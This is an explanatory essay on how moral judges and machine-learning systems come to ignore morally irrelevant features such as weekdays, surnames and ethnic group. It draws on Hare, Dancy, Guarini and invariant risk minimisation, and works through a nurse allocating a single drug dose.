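# Learning to ignore morally irrelevant features, and understanding why they are irrelevant

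## What it is for a feature of a case to be morally irrelevant

A feature of a case is morally irrelevant if, in that case, it makes no difference to what is right or to why it is right. Anyone who judges a moral case has to distinguish such features from the facts that bear on it. Philosophers have long discussed this distinction, mostly in debates about consistency and about what it is for something to be a reason. It is now an engineering problem too, because developers train AI systems on large collections of cases that people have already judged, and these systems can learn to respond to facts that should not affect the verdict.

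Suppose a nurse has one dose of a drug and two patients, Mrs Harding and Mr Bielski. According to the record, Harding will probably lose a kidney without the drug, while Bielski will recover either way, only more slowly. A doctor has promised the dose to Bielski. The record also gives the patients' surnames and ethnic groups, and the day of the week, Tuesday. Most people would give the dose to Harding because she needs it much more. They would feel some discomfort about breaking the promise, but none about ignoring the day of the week.

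The discomfort is appropriate because the promise still counts, even though Harding's need outweighs it. The nurse owes Bielski an explanation, and probably the next dose. Suppose that the doctor had made the promise to Harding instead. The nurse should still give Harding the dose, but now for two reasons rather than one. The definition mentions the "why" as well as the "what" because a change like this affects the reasons for the verdict but not the verdict itself.

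The obvious test for whether a feature is relevant is to change it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the right verdict changes. If the verdict changes, the feature is relevant, but an unchanged verdict doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. It may be a real consideration that something weightier outweighs, or it may support a verdict that other considerations already secure.

### Judging like cases alike

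A natural first proposal is to use consistency to separate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces the rule "treat like cases as like" back to Aristotle, and the British philosopher R. M. Hare made a version of it part of the meaning of moral words. As LeMasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability*, anyone who makes a moral judgement about one thing is committed to judging in the same way anything exactly like it, or like it in the relevant respects. Hare called this property universalizability. Suppose the nurse gives Harding the dose, then a week later meets two patients who match Harding and Bielski in every respect, and decides the other way. On Hare's view, she makes a logical error unless she can produce a principle that separates the two cases or admits that she is not making moral judgements.

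The thesis does not settle which features of a case are relevant. Hare himself said that no substantive moral judgement follows from universalizability alone. Imagine a nurse who gives a drug to the needier of two patients six days a week, but to the less needy one every Tuesday, whoever the patients are. If the day of the week is a relevant feature, she is treating like cases alike, and insisting that it is irrelevant assumes the very thing in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the demand for equal treatment "remains empty" until someone specifies the features that make two cases equal. Don Locke, one of the critics LeMasters discusses, complained of the "shattering triviality" that cases are alike unless they are different.

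Universalizability rules out treating a mere difference of identity as relevant, so the nurse may not favour Harding simply for being that individual. But any general feature might still mark a permissible distinction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* points out. General features include having the surname Harding, which other people share, and belonging to an ethnic group.

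Hare's answer to this is better than Locke's jibe suggests. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagines that A owes money to B, that B owes money to C, and that the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B would like to say that he ought to imprison A. If he says it, he must accept that C ought to imprison him, and he cannot sincerely prescribe that. C need not exist, since B only has to imagine himself in A's place. B can cite a difference between the cases, but only one that he would still accept as relevant if somebody else had the feature in question and he were the one to suffer. Similarly, the nurse with the Tuesday rule has to ask what she now thinks of a case in which she is the patient with the failing kidney and today is Tuesday, and presumably she then drops the rule.

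So the test can rule out the weekday, but only because the nurse does not want to lose a kidney. Logic requires her to keep the same verdict when the roles change, but the content of that verdict comes from what people want. The test therefore fails against someone whose wants are strange enough. A nurse passes it if she thinks the drug should always go to members of one ethnic group and sincerely accepts that she should go without it if she belonged to another. Hare called such a person a fanatic. He later tried to deal with this problem by requiring equal weight for the preferences of everyone affected. This turned his argument into a version of utilitarianism, and many readers doubted that so much could follow from the logic of the word "ought".

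Alasdair MacIntyre denied that all moral judgements are universalizable. A pacifist, for example, may believe that he must refuse to fight and yet not condemn responsible people who do. MacIntyre may be right about such cases, but it is hard to extend that exemption to a nurse who shares out a drug, because she is judging other people's claims, not her own vocation.

### Why no list of irrelevant features will do

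If consistency cannot supply the relevant features, a list may not supply them either. Jonathan Dancy gives a reason to think that no list can sort relevant features, such as need and promises, from irrelevant ones, such as surnames and weekdays. Dancy is the leading defender of moral particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. Its core, as he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is holism about reasons: a fact that supports an action in one case may be irrelevant in another and count against the action in a third. His simplest example is about perception rather than morality. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you believe that you have just taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe that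 it is blue, and is no longer even a weak reason to believe that it is red.

In a slightly different version of the nurse's case, the ward receives one dose each morning, Harding and Bielski need it equally, and the doctor promised Bielski Tuesday's dose. On Tuesday the nurse should give the dose to Bielski. On Monday the promise gives him no claim, and she might as well toss a coin. The day of the week was as irrelevant as anything in the original record, but here it determines whether Bielski has a stronger claim than Harding.

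It does not settle it in the way that need would. Nobody thinks that Tuesday is itself a point in Bielski's favour. Dancy has a vocabulary for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates with a funny remark:

- The humour *favours* making the remark.
- An audience that will appreciate it *enables* the humour to be a reason, without being a further reason.
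- An unduly sombre mood in the room *intensifies* the reason, and other facts can *attenuate* it, which is to say weaken it.
- If the remark would also be offensive, that may *defeat* the reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all.

In the nurse's case, the promise favours giving Bielski the dose, and the fact that today is Tuesday enables the promise to favour it. If Bielski turned down a bed at another hospital because he was counting on the dose, his claim is stronger. If he got the promise by lying about his symptoms, he probably has no claim. Although one wouldn't cite the weekday, the refused bed or the lie first, all three are morally relevant under the definition because each affects what is right or why it is right.

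Philosophers disagree about how to classify these roles. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, argues that enabling, intensifying and attenuating are all forms of a single relation, supplementation, which reduces Dancy's four basic relations to two. Others would include all the background conditions in the reason itself, so that Bielski's claim rests on the complex fact that the doctor promised him Tuesday's dose and today is Tuesday. A reason that detailed can count the same way in every case where it occurs, but it will seldom occur in more than one. The disagreement matters little here, because on either view a judge who has learned to always disregard the day will misjudge Bielski's claim on Tuesday.

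Holism is also weaker than it may sound. Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, reply that the influence of context can itself follow rules. "Ignore the day unless a promise, a deadline or the treatment itself depends on it" is a reasonable rule of this kind. Kant arguably treated happiness in the same way. On his view, the fact that an act would make someone happier counts in its favour if the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. So the example of the promised Tuesday dose is compatible with moral principles, but it rules out any scheme that sorts features into relevant and irrelevant once and for all, without looking at the rest of the case. Particularists also face the awkward question of whether anybody could learn to judge well if the influence of context followed no finite pattern.

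Any two cases that differ morally must also differ in some non-moral way, so there is, in principle, an enormous function that takes complete descriptions of cases to correct verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, particularists and generalists agree that this function is not a moral principle, because it would be full of potentially irrelevant information and would explain nothing. This bears directly on machines. A table that gave the right answer for every possible ward, with surnames and weekdays included in the descriptions, could be free of error and still not explain why Harding should get the drug.

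Dancy suggests that a good judge knows not a list but a range of ways in which a feature can contribute, much as a competent speaker knows the word "and". English speakers easily understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", though neither fits the textbook meaning of conjunction. Marshall, in *ethics without principles*, reports that Dancy also holds that no empirical enquiry is sufficient to establish relevance. If he is right, counting how often the weekday went along with the verdict in past cases cannot by itself show whether the weekday matters.

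### Incidental detail, presentation and social bias

The factors that ought to leave a verdict alone get into judgements by different routes, and it helps to keep them apart.

Some morally irrelevant features are incidental details, which are true of the case but make no moral difference. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) write in *Discerning What Matters* that people who come across an injured person in the street see at once that the injury matters and disregard the day of the week, the lighting and the person's clothes. They call the ability to pick out the relevant features from unfiltered information "moral sensitivity". They complain that most tests of language models (AI systems that produce text) don't measure it, because whoever wrote the test case has already removed the irrelevant details.

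The nurse's verdict might also depend on her mood or on how the case is presented, such as whether she reads Bielski's entry or Harding's first, or whether a colleague describes the choice as saving a kidney or as breaking a promise. Strictly speaking, these are not features of the case, but a verdict that changes with them goes wrong in much the same way as one that changes with the weekday. Presentation can affect language models' answers too. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes a finding that models gave substantially different and even opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the researchers asked for a brief open-ended reply or offered multiple choices.

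Surname and ethnic group differ from the weekday because people have long let them bias their judgments. In a set of past verdicts, the weekday will usually correlate with who got the drug only by chance, whereas ethnic group may correlate with it systematically because the people who gave the verdicts let it influence them. A surname can do harm in both ways, since it may correlate with the verdicts by chance or because it is a clue to someone's ethnic group.

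A fixed list of irrelevant features would fail even for a person's group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes compensation for discrimination among the grounds that people usually think can justify unequal treatment. People therefore disagree in some cases about whether a person's group is irrelevant or central, and somebody has to decide which view the training data will reflect.

### Performance and competence

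Suppose a system trained on thousands of ward records gives Harding the dose regardless of the day or the surnames. This is filtering, which means that the system's verdicts do not vary with an irrelevant feature, whatever the cause. Can learning from examples produce filtering for social bias and presentation as well as for stray details? And what, besides stable verdicts, would show that the system understands why the day and the surname do not matter?

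According to UAB Reporter, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate moral outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," says the philosopher Joshua May, one of the co-authors. In their examples, lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but whether a lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no moral difference.

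Kilov and colleagues use an analogy with arithmetic to argue for a similar distinction. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and nobody would call it mathematically competent. The analogy is good but limited, because arithmetic has an agreed way of showing that a popular answer is mistaken and ethics often does not.

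It is hard to tell from a system's answers whether it has only learned to ignore weekdays or understands why they seldom matter. Both kinds of system will give the same answer about the original record. They will probably give different answers about the dose that the doctor promised for Tuesday, but a system trained on enough dated promises might also get Bielski's case right without understanding anything about promises.

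## How a learner comes to ignore a feature

A system can learn to ignore the day of the week without containing any rule about days. It can do this through statistical learning, which adjusts a system so that its outputs fit the regularities in a set of examples. Here the examples are past ward records, each with the nurse's verdict. The learner predicts the verdict in each record, compares its prediction with the actual verdict, and changes its settings slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, a feature has little or no influence if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known.

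### Fitting weights to judged cases

Logistic regression is one of the simplest learners of this kind. It describes each case by a row of numbers, one for each feature, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Learning consists of finding good weights. A common version looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\theta_j|$$

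- $m$ is the number of cases and $n$ is the number of features.
- $x_i$ is the description of case $i$, and $y_i$ is the nurse's verdict on it.
- $\theta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$. If it is zero, the feature has no effect on the prediction.
- $p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta)$ is the probability that the learner gave to the verdict the nurse actually reached. The negative logarithm of this probability is the log-loss. It is 0 if the learner was certain of the right verdict, about 0.7 if it gave that verdict a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The first term averages this over all the cases.
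- The second term is the L1 penalty. It adds up the sizes of the weights, ignoring plus and minus signs, and $\lambda$ sets the price. A weight is worth having only if it lowers the average log-loss by more than it costs.

Suppose Harding and Bielski compete for a single dose on four occasions, and the nurse always gives it to whoever needs it more. Need then determines the verdict, and the day varies independently of need. Let the need feature be +1 when Harding's need is greater and −1 when Bielski's is, and let the day feature be +1 on Tuesday and −1 on Thursday.

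| Record | Greater need | Day | Dose goes to | Pull on need | Pull on day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harding | Tuesday | Harding | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Harding | Thursday | Harding | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Bielski | Tuesday | Bielski | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Bielski | Thursday | Bielski | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The learner starts with both weights at zero, so it gives Harding a probability of 0.5 in every record. That is 0.5 too low in records 1 and 2, and 0.5 too high in records 3 and 4. To update a weight, the learner multiplies the error in each record by the value of the feature, which gives the "pull" in the last two columns, and averages the pulls. The average pull on need is 0.5, so its weight rises. The pulls on the day cancel out. They still do as the weight on need rises, because the errors shrink equally in all four records, so the weight on the day stays at zero. The weight on need stops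 rising when its average pull has fallen to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, this happens at a weight of about 2.2, where the learner gives each correct verdict a probability of 0.9.

Real records are seldom so well balanced. Suppose a fifth comes from another Tuesday on which Harding needs the dose more and gets it. Harding has now received the dose on two of three Tuesdays but only one of two Thursdays, so the day alone slightly predicts the verdict. But need already accounts for the verdict in the new record. Once the weight on need has settled, the pull on the day is only 0.02, well below the penalty of 0.1, so the weight on the day stays at exactly zero. Without the penalty, that weight would settle at about 0.2, and the learner would slightly favour Harding on Tuesdays.

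### Coincidences in a small sample

A realistic record has far more than two features. Suppose there are 100 cases and 1,000 irrelevant features, such as surnames, room numbers and the colour of the curtains. By the usual 5% standard, a correlation is significant if chance alone would produce one that strong no more than one time in twenty, so about 50 of the 1,000 features will correlate significantly with the verdict by chance. A two-valued feature can pass this test by matching the verdict in about 60 of the 100 cases, and the best match among the 1,000 features will probably agree with the verdict in about 66.

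The learner can also combine these coincidences. When there are more features than cases, it can almost always find weights that fit every verdict, even if the verdicts were random. It would then make no mistakes on its training records but be useless for the next patient, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

Collecting more cases helps, though it does not reduce the number of coincidences. With 10,000 cases, about 50 of the irrelevant features would still pass the 5% test. But the correlation needed to pass would fall from about 0.2 with 100 cases to about 0.02, so each coincidence would have much less effect on the predictions.

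The penalty removes any feature whose pull stays below $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too low, features that match the verdicts by coincidence remain, and if it is too high, real considerations are removed as well. In the four-record example, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 or more would reduce even the weight on need to zero. The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to set some cases aside, fit the weights on the rest using several values of $\lambda$, and keep the value that best predicts the cases set aside. This helps because a surname that happened to go with the verdict in one set of cases will probably not do so in the other.

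Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, tested this procedure with 100 training cases and up to 1,000 features, only one of them relevant. The error rate stayed very low with the L1 penalty but quickly approached 0.5, or chance level, with the L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights. Squaring makes the penalty on small weights tiny, so the L2 penalty leaves many small weights on features that match the answers only by coincidence, while the L1 penalty sets most of these weights to exactly zero. Ng also proved that the number of cases that is enough with the L1 penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, a factor that doubles when the number of features goes from a thousand to a million.

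The same paper also contains a less encouraging proof that, for some problems with only one relevant feature, L2 regression and ordinary neural networks need a number of cases that grows in proportion to the number of features. This is a worst-case result from 2004 about networks that start from random weights. It is not a forecast for language models, which have already learned from enormous amounts of text before they are given a moral case, and which work out their own features instead of receiving a list.

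### Whether there is a pattern to learn

All of this assumes that moral verdicts follow some pattern. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith turned that assumption into an argument against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (first published in 2000). They start from how descriptive facts change our judgements. We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgement.

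People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, not by going through every possible combination of such facts, and then apply it to cases they have never met. According to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, they could not do this if right acts had nothing descriptive in common, because the examples would contain no pattern to learn. They are arguing against the view that morality is "shapeless", which *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defines as the view that the actions to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common.

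Dancy had already answered this charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He did not think that learning from examples requires them to be similar in a way that only a generalist can accept. He also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules.

The learnability argument is sound but limited. If coin tosses decided the verdicts, no learner would do better than chance on new cases, however many old ones it had seen. So success on new cases is evidence of a pattern. Neural networks are also an awkward example for Dancy, because a trained network is a finite formula. If it gets new cases right from non-moral descriptions alone, then right acts do have a descriptive shape, at least over the range of cases tested, because the formula picks them out.

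But a pattern need not be a principle that people could use. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A standard that filled a thousand encyclopaedia volumes would not be surveyable, though a computer might be able to use it. Learnability gives no reason to expect a surveyable pattern. Nor does the pattern have to cover every possible case, since some philosophers regard moral wisdom as a skill that can fail in entirely new circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith eventually becomes an attempt to derive moral principles from the meanings of moral words, which is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that there are such principles. A system learning to ignore weekdays only needs the verdicts to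 be regular across the sort of cases it will meet.

### Guarini's networks

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, took up Dancy's suggestion and began publishing experiments with networks in 2006. The networks are tiny by current standards and now mainly of historical interest. A later version, the Moral Case Classifier, reads a case one phrase at a time and classifies the action as permissible or impermissible. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The cases draw on six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

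He trained the network in two ways. "Straight" training gave it the correct verdict only at the end of a case, while "subcase" training gave it a verdict at each stage, on the description so far. Subcase training was always faster, and it worked for some networks that straight training could not train. This makes sense because a verdict at each stage gives the network pairs of descriptions that differ by a single phrase, which show what that phrase contributes.

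Guarini also looked at contrasting cases that might lead someone to revise a verdict. One contrast comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on abortion, in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden like this as permissible, and killing someone for the same reason as impermissible. He then examined how the network represented all 326 cases internally. Permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the main dimension, and a case of killing to escape a burden fell on the impermissible side. However, Guarini argues that this case was closer to the permissible cases by another measure of distance.

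A similarity like this sometimes persuades people to reclassify a case, as Thomson hoped it would with abortion after rape. The network could not reclassify a case this way. Guarini (2013) acknowledges in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* that it cannot represent reasons explicitly or offer them to itself or anyone else. Another process would have to detect the similarity and re-evaluate the verdict.

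Guarini concludes that the network behaves as if it followed contributory standards. Killing, for example, always counts against an action, though by how much depends on the case. If he is right, the networks do not support Dancy's more radical view. But Guarini chose the verdicts and wrote the cases in a very small vocabulary, so the regularity may come from his choices rather than from morality. The experiments also provide little evidence about filtering, because the descriptions contain hardly anything the network ought to ignore apart from whether the agent is Jack or Jill.

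### How people infer the scope of a rule

People often learn a rule from a handful of examples, and often only from examples of breaking it. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains how this could work statistically. According to *Learning social rules*, a blog post from the same year, participants saw sample violations of a rule and then judged new cases. If the samples described someone whose action caused an outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes of the same sort, but not to people who merely failed to prevent the outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one sample violation was enough for participants to draw this distinction.

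Nichols and colleagues explain this with the "size principle", which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. Suppose a new nurse wants to know whether a ward rule forbids only leaving a drug cabinet open, or also walking past one that a colleague has left open. She hears about three violations, and in each the offender left the cabinet open. Under the wider rule, if the two kinds of violation were equally common, the chance that all three would be of the first kind would be $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight. Under the narrower rule, all three would certainly be of that kind. The examples therefore favour the narrower rule by eight to one.

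This reasoning works just as well for irrelevant features. If all three violations happened on a Tuesday, and violations are equally common on every day of the week, the examples favour a rule that applies only on Tuesdays over one that applies every day by $7^3$, or 343, to one. A sensible nurse would still reject the Tuesday rule, so she must start with a strong presumption against rules about weekdays. Ayars and Nichols propose that their participants inferred a rule about acts from a single example because people have already learned many rules, most of which prohibit acts, and have formed a general expectation about what rules are like, rather than because of an innate bias. The presumption against weekday rules could arise in the same way, since a person who has learned hundreds of rules, hardly any of which mention the day, has evidence that the next one won't either. If so, people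 can learn that a whole class of features is usually irrelevant, and they need not discover it afresh for each rule.

Statistical learning does not guarantee that the distinctions people learn are morally sound. Utilitarians, for example, deny that the difference between causing harm and allowing it matters in itself. A learner who hears only about harmful acts will pick up that distinction whether or not utilitarians are right.

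The learner in the ward example likewise depends on the verdicts it receives. It ignores the weekday because, once need is known, the day doesn't help predict the verdict. If earlier nurses had drawn lots for the dose, need wouldn't have helped predict the verdict either, and the learner would have learned to ignore need just as thoroughly.

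## When the training cases cannot show which feature to ignore

The learner in the ward example dropped the weekday because need and the day varied independently in its records. Real records often lack that variety. Suppose a larger set of records covers many different pairs of patients, each with one patient from each of two ethnic groups. The patient who needs the dose more is always from the same group, and the nurse always gives that patient the dose. Even if the nurses considered only need, the group column is identical to the need column, so training pushes both weights equally.

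With the penalty at 0.1, as before, the two weights must add up to about 2.2, but the records don't determine how to divide that total. The learner could put all of it on need, all of it on group, or 1.1 on each. All three rules give every recorded verdict a probability of 0.9 and incur the same penalty. They disagree only about pairs missing from the records, in which the needier patient belongs to the other group. That patient's chance of getting the dose is 0.9 under the rule that uses need, 0.1 under the rule that uses group, and 0.5 under the mixed rule.

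More records of the same kind would not help. Testing on held-out cases can expose chance coincidences, but it would not help here because those cases have the same pattern as the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source. Which predictor it returns may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights. In systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, they found that predictors with equal held-out scores behaved differently on "stress tests", which use inputs designed to probe one aspect of behaviour.

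### When the irrelevant feature predicts better

When both features fit the records equally well, the learner still has some chance of getting the right rule. Suppose instead that the records are noisy, and need matches the recorded verdict in 75% of cases while group matches it in 85%. A learner that can use only one feature will use group, since that gives 15% errors instead of 25%. If it can use both, and their mismatches are independent, the best weights without a penalty are about 1.1 on need and 1.7 on group. Need still has some influence, but the learner follows group whenever the two features point to different patients.

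D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, to distinguish it from underspecification. A rule that uses only need is no longer among the best predictors of the records, so training that works perfectly will reject it. Their example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions that Winkler and colleagues studied in 2019. It relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did predict the diagnosis, but it would be missing when the system had to make the diagnosis itself.

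Deleting the group column doesn't stop a learner from relying on group, because other features can stand in for it. Suppose a patient's postcode indicates the right group nine times out of ten and has no other connection with the verdict. Postcode then matches the verdict in 78% of cases (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1), which is still more often than need does. If postcode is deleted too, the learner still has surname, first language and the name of the family doctor, and it can combine several weak clues into a strong one. Deleting everything that correlates with group would also delete need in the first set of records.

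*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that demonstrates this problem using photographs. The task was to tell whether a person was smiling, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training pictures. A model trained in the ordinary way, without gender labels, reached 91% accuracy on the training pictures but only 48% in the worst test condition, presumably because a person's gender is usually visible from the face even without a label.

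### Comparing environments

If the records come from two hospitals, the learner can look for features that correlate with the verdict in the same way at both. Each hospital is an "environment", a source of cases with its own correlations between features and verdicts. Suppose need matches the verdict in 75% of cases at each hospital, while group matches it in 80% at one and 90% at the other, perhaps because each hospital kept its records selectively. A weight fitted to need alone would be about 1.1 at both hospitals, while a weight fitted to group alone would be about 1.4 at the first and 2.2 at the second. This difference lets the learner identify group as a spurious correlate, a feature that predicts the verdict in the training cases without making it correct.

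Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a training objective:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the predictor and $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$. The second term is a penalty that measures how steeply the loss in that environment would change if we multiplied the predictor's output by a number $w$ and moved $w$ slightly away from 1. A predictor that relies on group should be more confident at the hospital where group matches the verdict in 90% of cases and less confident at the other, so no single level of confidence is best at both and the penalty stays above zero. A predictor that relies on need can bring the penalty to zero. As in the previous section, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

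"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with almost the same numbers as the two hospitals. Each label recorded whether the digit was below five, but a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a model that read every digit correctly would be right 75% of the time. The images were coloured red or green so that colour matched the label in 80% of one training environment, 90% of the other and only 10% of the test environment. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training images and 17.1% on the test because the model had learned to use colour. The new objective scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A model that saw only grey images scored 73.0% on the test, so the model trained with the new objective came fairly close to ignoring colour without being told to ignore it.

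Two environments will not always be enough. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theorem for linear models that requires about $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of features and $r$ measures how much information the predictor keeps about them. With ten features, that is 19 environments if $r$ is 1 and seven if $r$ is 5. They couldn't prove a version for nonlinear models, which include every neural network of practical interest.

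Later papers differ on how many environments are needed because they make different assumptions. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) needs one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, or fewer when there are several possible verdicts. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) needs a number that grows only logarithmically with the spurious dimensions, in a model where the features follow bell curves and the spurious ones vary randomly between environments. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that two auxiliary environments can reveal the causal structure if the causal equations are invertible and the environments vary enough.

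*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that recovering the stable features is statistically impossible when the environments are too alike. In the model it studies, recovery requires every spurious component to show up in some difference between environments. If group matches the verdict in 85% of cases at each of ten hospitals, the ten are no better than one, and if the nurses at all ten favour the same group, comparing the hospitals will not expose the bias. Adding one well-chosen environment can help more than adding many similar ones. In small simulations, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) found that two environments left two candidate sets of features that both looked stable, and a third environment eliminated one of them.

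Stability does not always single out the causes, even in theory. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that if the verdict depends on its causes in the same way everywhere, any set of features that contains all of those causes and none of the verdict's consequences is stable. So if need alone is stable, need together with the colour of the curtains is stable too. This is harmless, because the curtains add nothing to the prediction once need is known. But without further assumptions, a stable set may also leave out a cause or include a consequence.

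The objective has also had problems in practice. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a predictor that uses unstable features can pass the test in the training environments and score better there than the best predictor that uses only stable ones. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) divided coloured digits into environments in two ways and found the objective no better than ordinary training in either case. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reran Colored MNIST with variations and found the clearest failures when colour was the stable feature and the digit was not. Since ordinary training is simpler, anyone using the method on moral verdicts would want separate evidence that it had worked.

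### When nobody recorded the environments

Developers usually pool their data and shuffle it. In the ward example, this would mean deleting the hospital's name from each record, and then two quite different histories could lie behind the same data:

- The nurses followed need, which matches the verdict in 75% of cases at both hospitals. Selective record-keeping made group match it in 80% of cases at one hospital and 90% at the other.
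- The nurses followed group, which matches the verdict in 85% of cases at both hospitals. Afterwards they wrote down a level of need to justify what they had done, and it fits the verdict in 80% of cases at one hospital and 70% at the other.

If the hospitals are equally large, both histories produce a pool in which need matches the verdict in 75% of cases and group matches it in 85%. Each combination of matches and mismatches is also as common in one pool as in the other. For instance, both features match the verdict in 63.75% of cases, and neither does in 3.75%. No analysis of the pooled records can therefore show which history produced them.

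These numbers come from a counterexample by Lin and colleagues, who also prove a general theorem. They assume that the verdict depends on certain features plus independent noise, and they count those direct causes as the invariant features. They also assume that the spurious features have some association with the verdict. Then, for any pooled data, another possible process generates exactly the same data but has different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the first process. Identifying which features to ignore therefore requires information or assumptions beyond the features and verdicts.

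Several earlier methods had appeared to work without environment labels. Lin and colleagues tested two of them on Colored MNIST and on a reversed version in which colour was the stable feature and digit shape was spurious.

| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Guessing the environments from a first model's errors | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
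| Giving extra weight to cases a biased model gets wrong | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

The method that guesses the environments does very well on the original test, but not when the spurious and relevant features swap roles. It relies on the assumption that the feature ordinary training picks up first is the spurious one, which happened to be true in the original test.

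Their own proposal uses an extra piece of information $Z$ about each case, such as its date or location, to work out a division into environments, $\rho(Z)$. It succeeds if two conditions hold:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\qquad\text{and}\qquad H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))\ge C>0$$

$H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the verdict $Y$. The first condition requires that, once the invariant features $X_v$ are known, no division based on $Z$ gives any more information about the verdict. The second requires that, for each spurious feature $X_s$, some division changes how well that feature predicts the verdict. The proof also assumes that the learner is sufficiently flexible, that adding features cannot hide a spurious feature's instability, and that every feature carries some information about the verdict that the others lack. The last assumption excludes the ward where need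 and group always coincide, and the method does not help there.

Results on the smiling task depended heavily on the choice of $Z$. With one extra annotation per photograph, such as whether the person looked young, accuracy in the worst test condition was 48%. It rose to 63% with four annotations and 67% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which had the gender labels, reached 75%.

Someone also has to know that $Z$ does not itself affect the verdict. The day of the week might be a good choice on an ordinary ward, because it is morally irrelevant there, but it would be a poor one on the ward where the doctor promised Bielski Tuesday's dose.

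### Naming the feature in advance

A hospital that already knows ethnic group should not affect the verdict could simply require this. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) states the requirement as a condition on pairs of cases:

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

$X(z)$ is the description the case would have had if the named feature had been $z$, and $f$ is the predictor. So the prediction for a patient must be the same as if that patient had belonged to the other group.

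Nobody observes both members of such a pair. The paper therefore derives consequences of the condition that developers can check in ordinary data, and partly enforces the condition by penalising predictors that violate them. For example, developers could check that the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, or that they have the same distribution among patients who received the same verdict. When the groups have received the dose at different rates, a useful predictor can't normally pass both checks. The right check depends on how group and verdict came to be linked, and according to the paper, a method suited to one causal structure may do badly under another.

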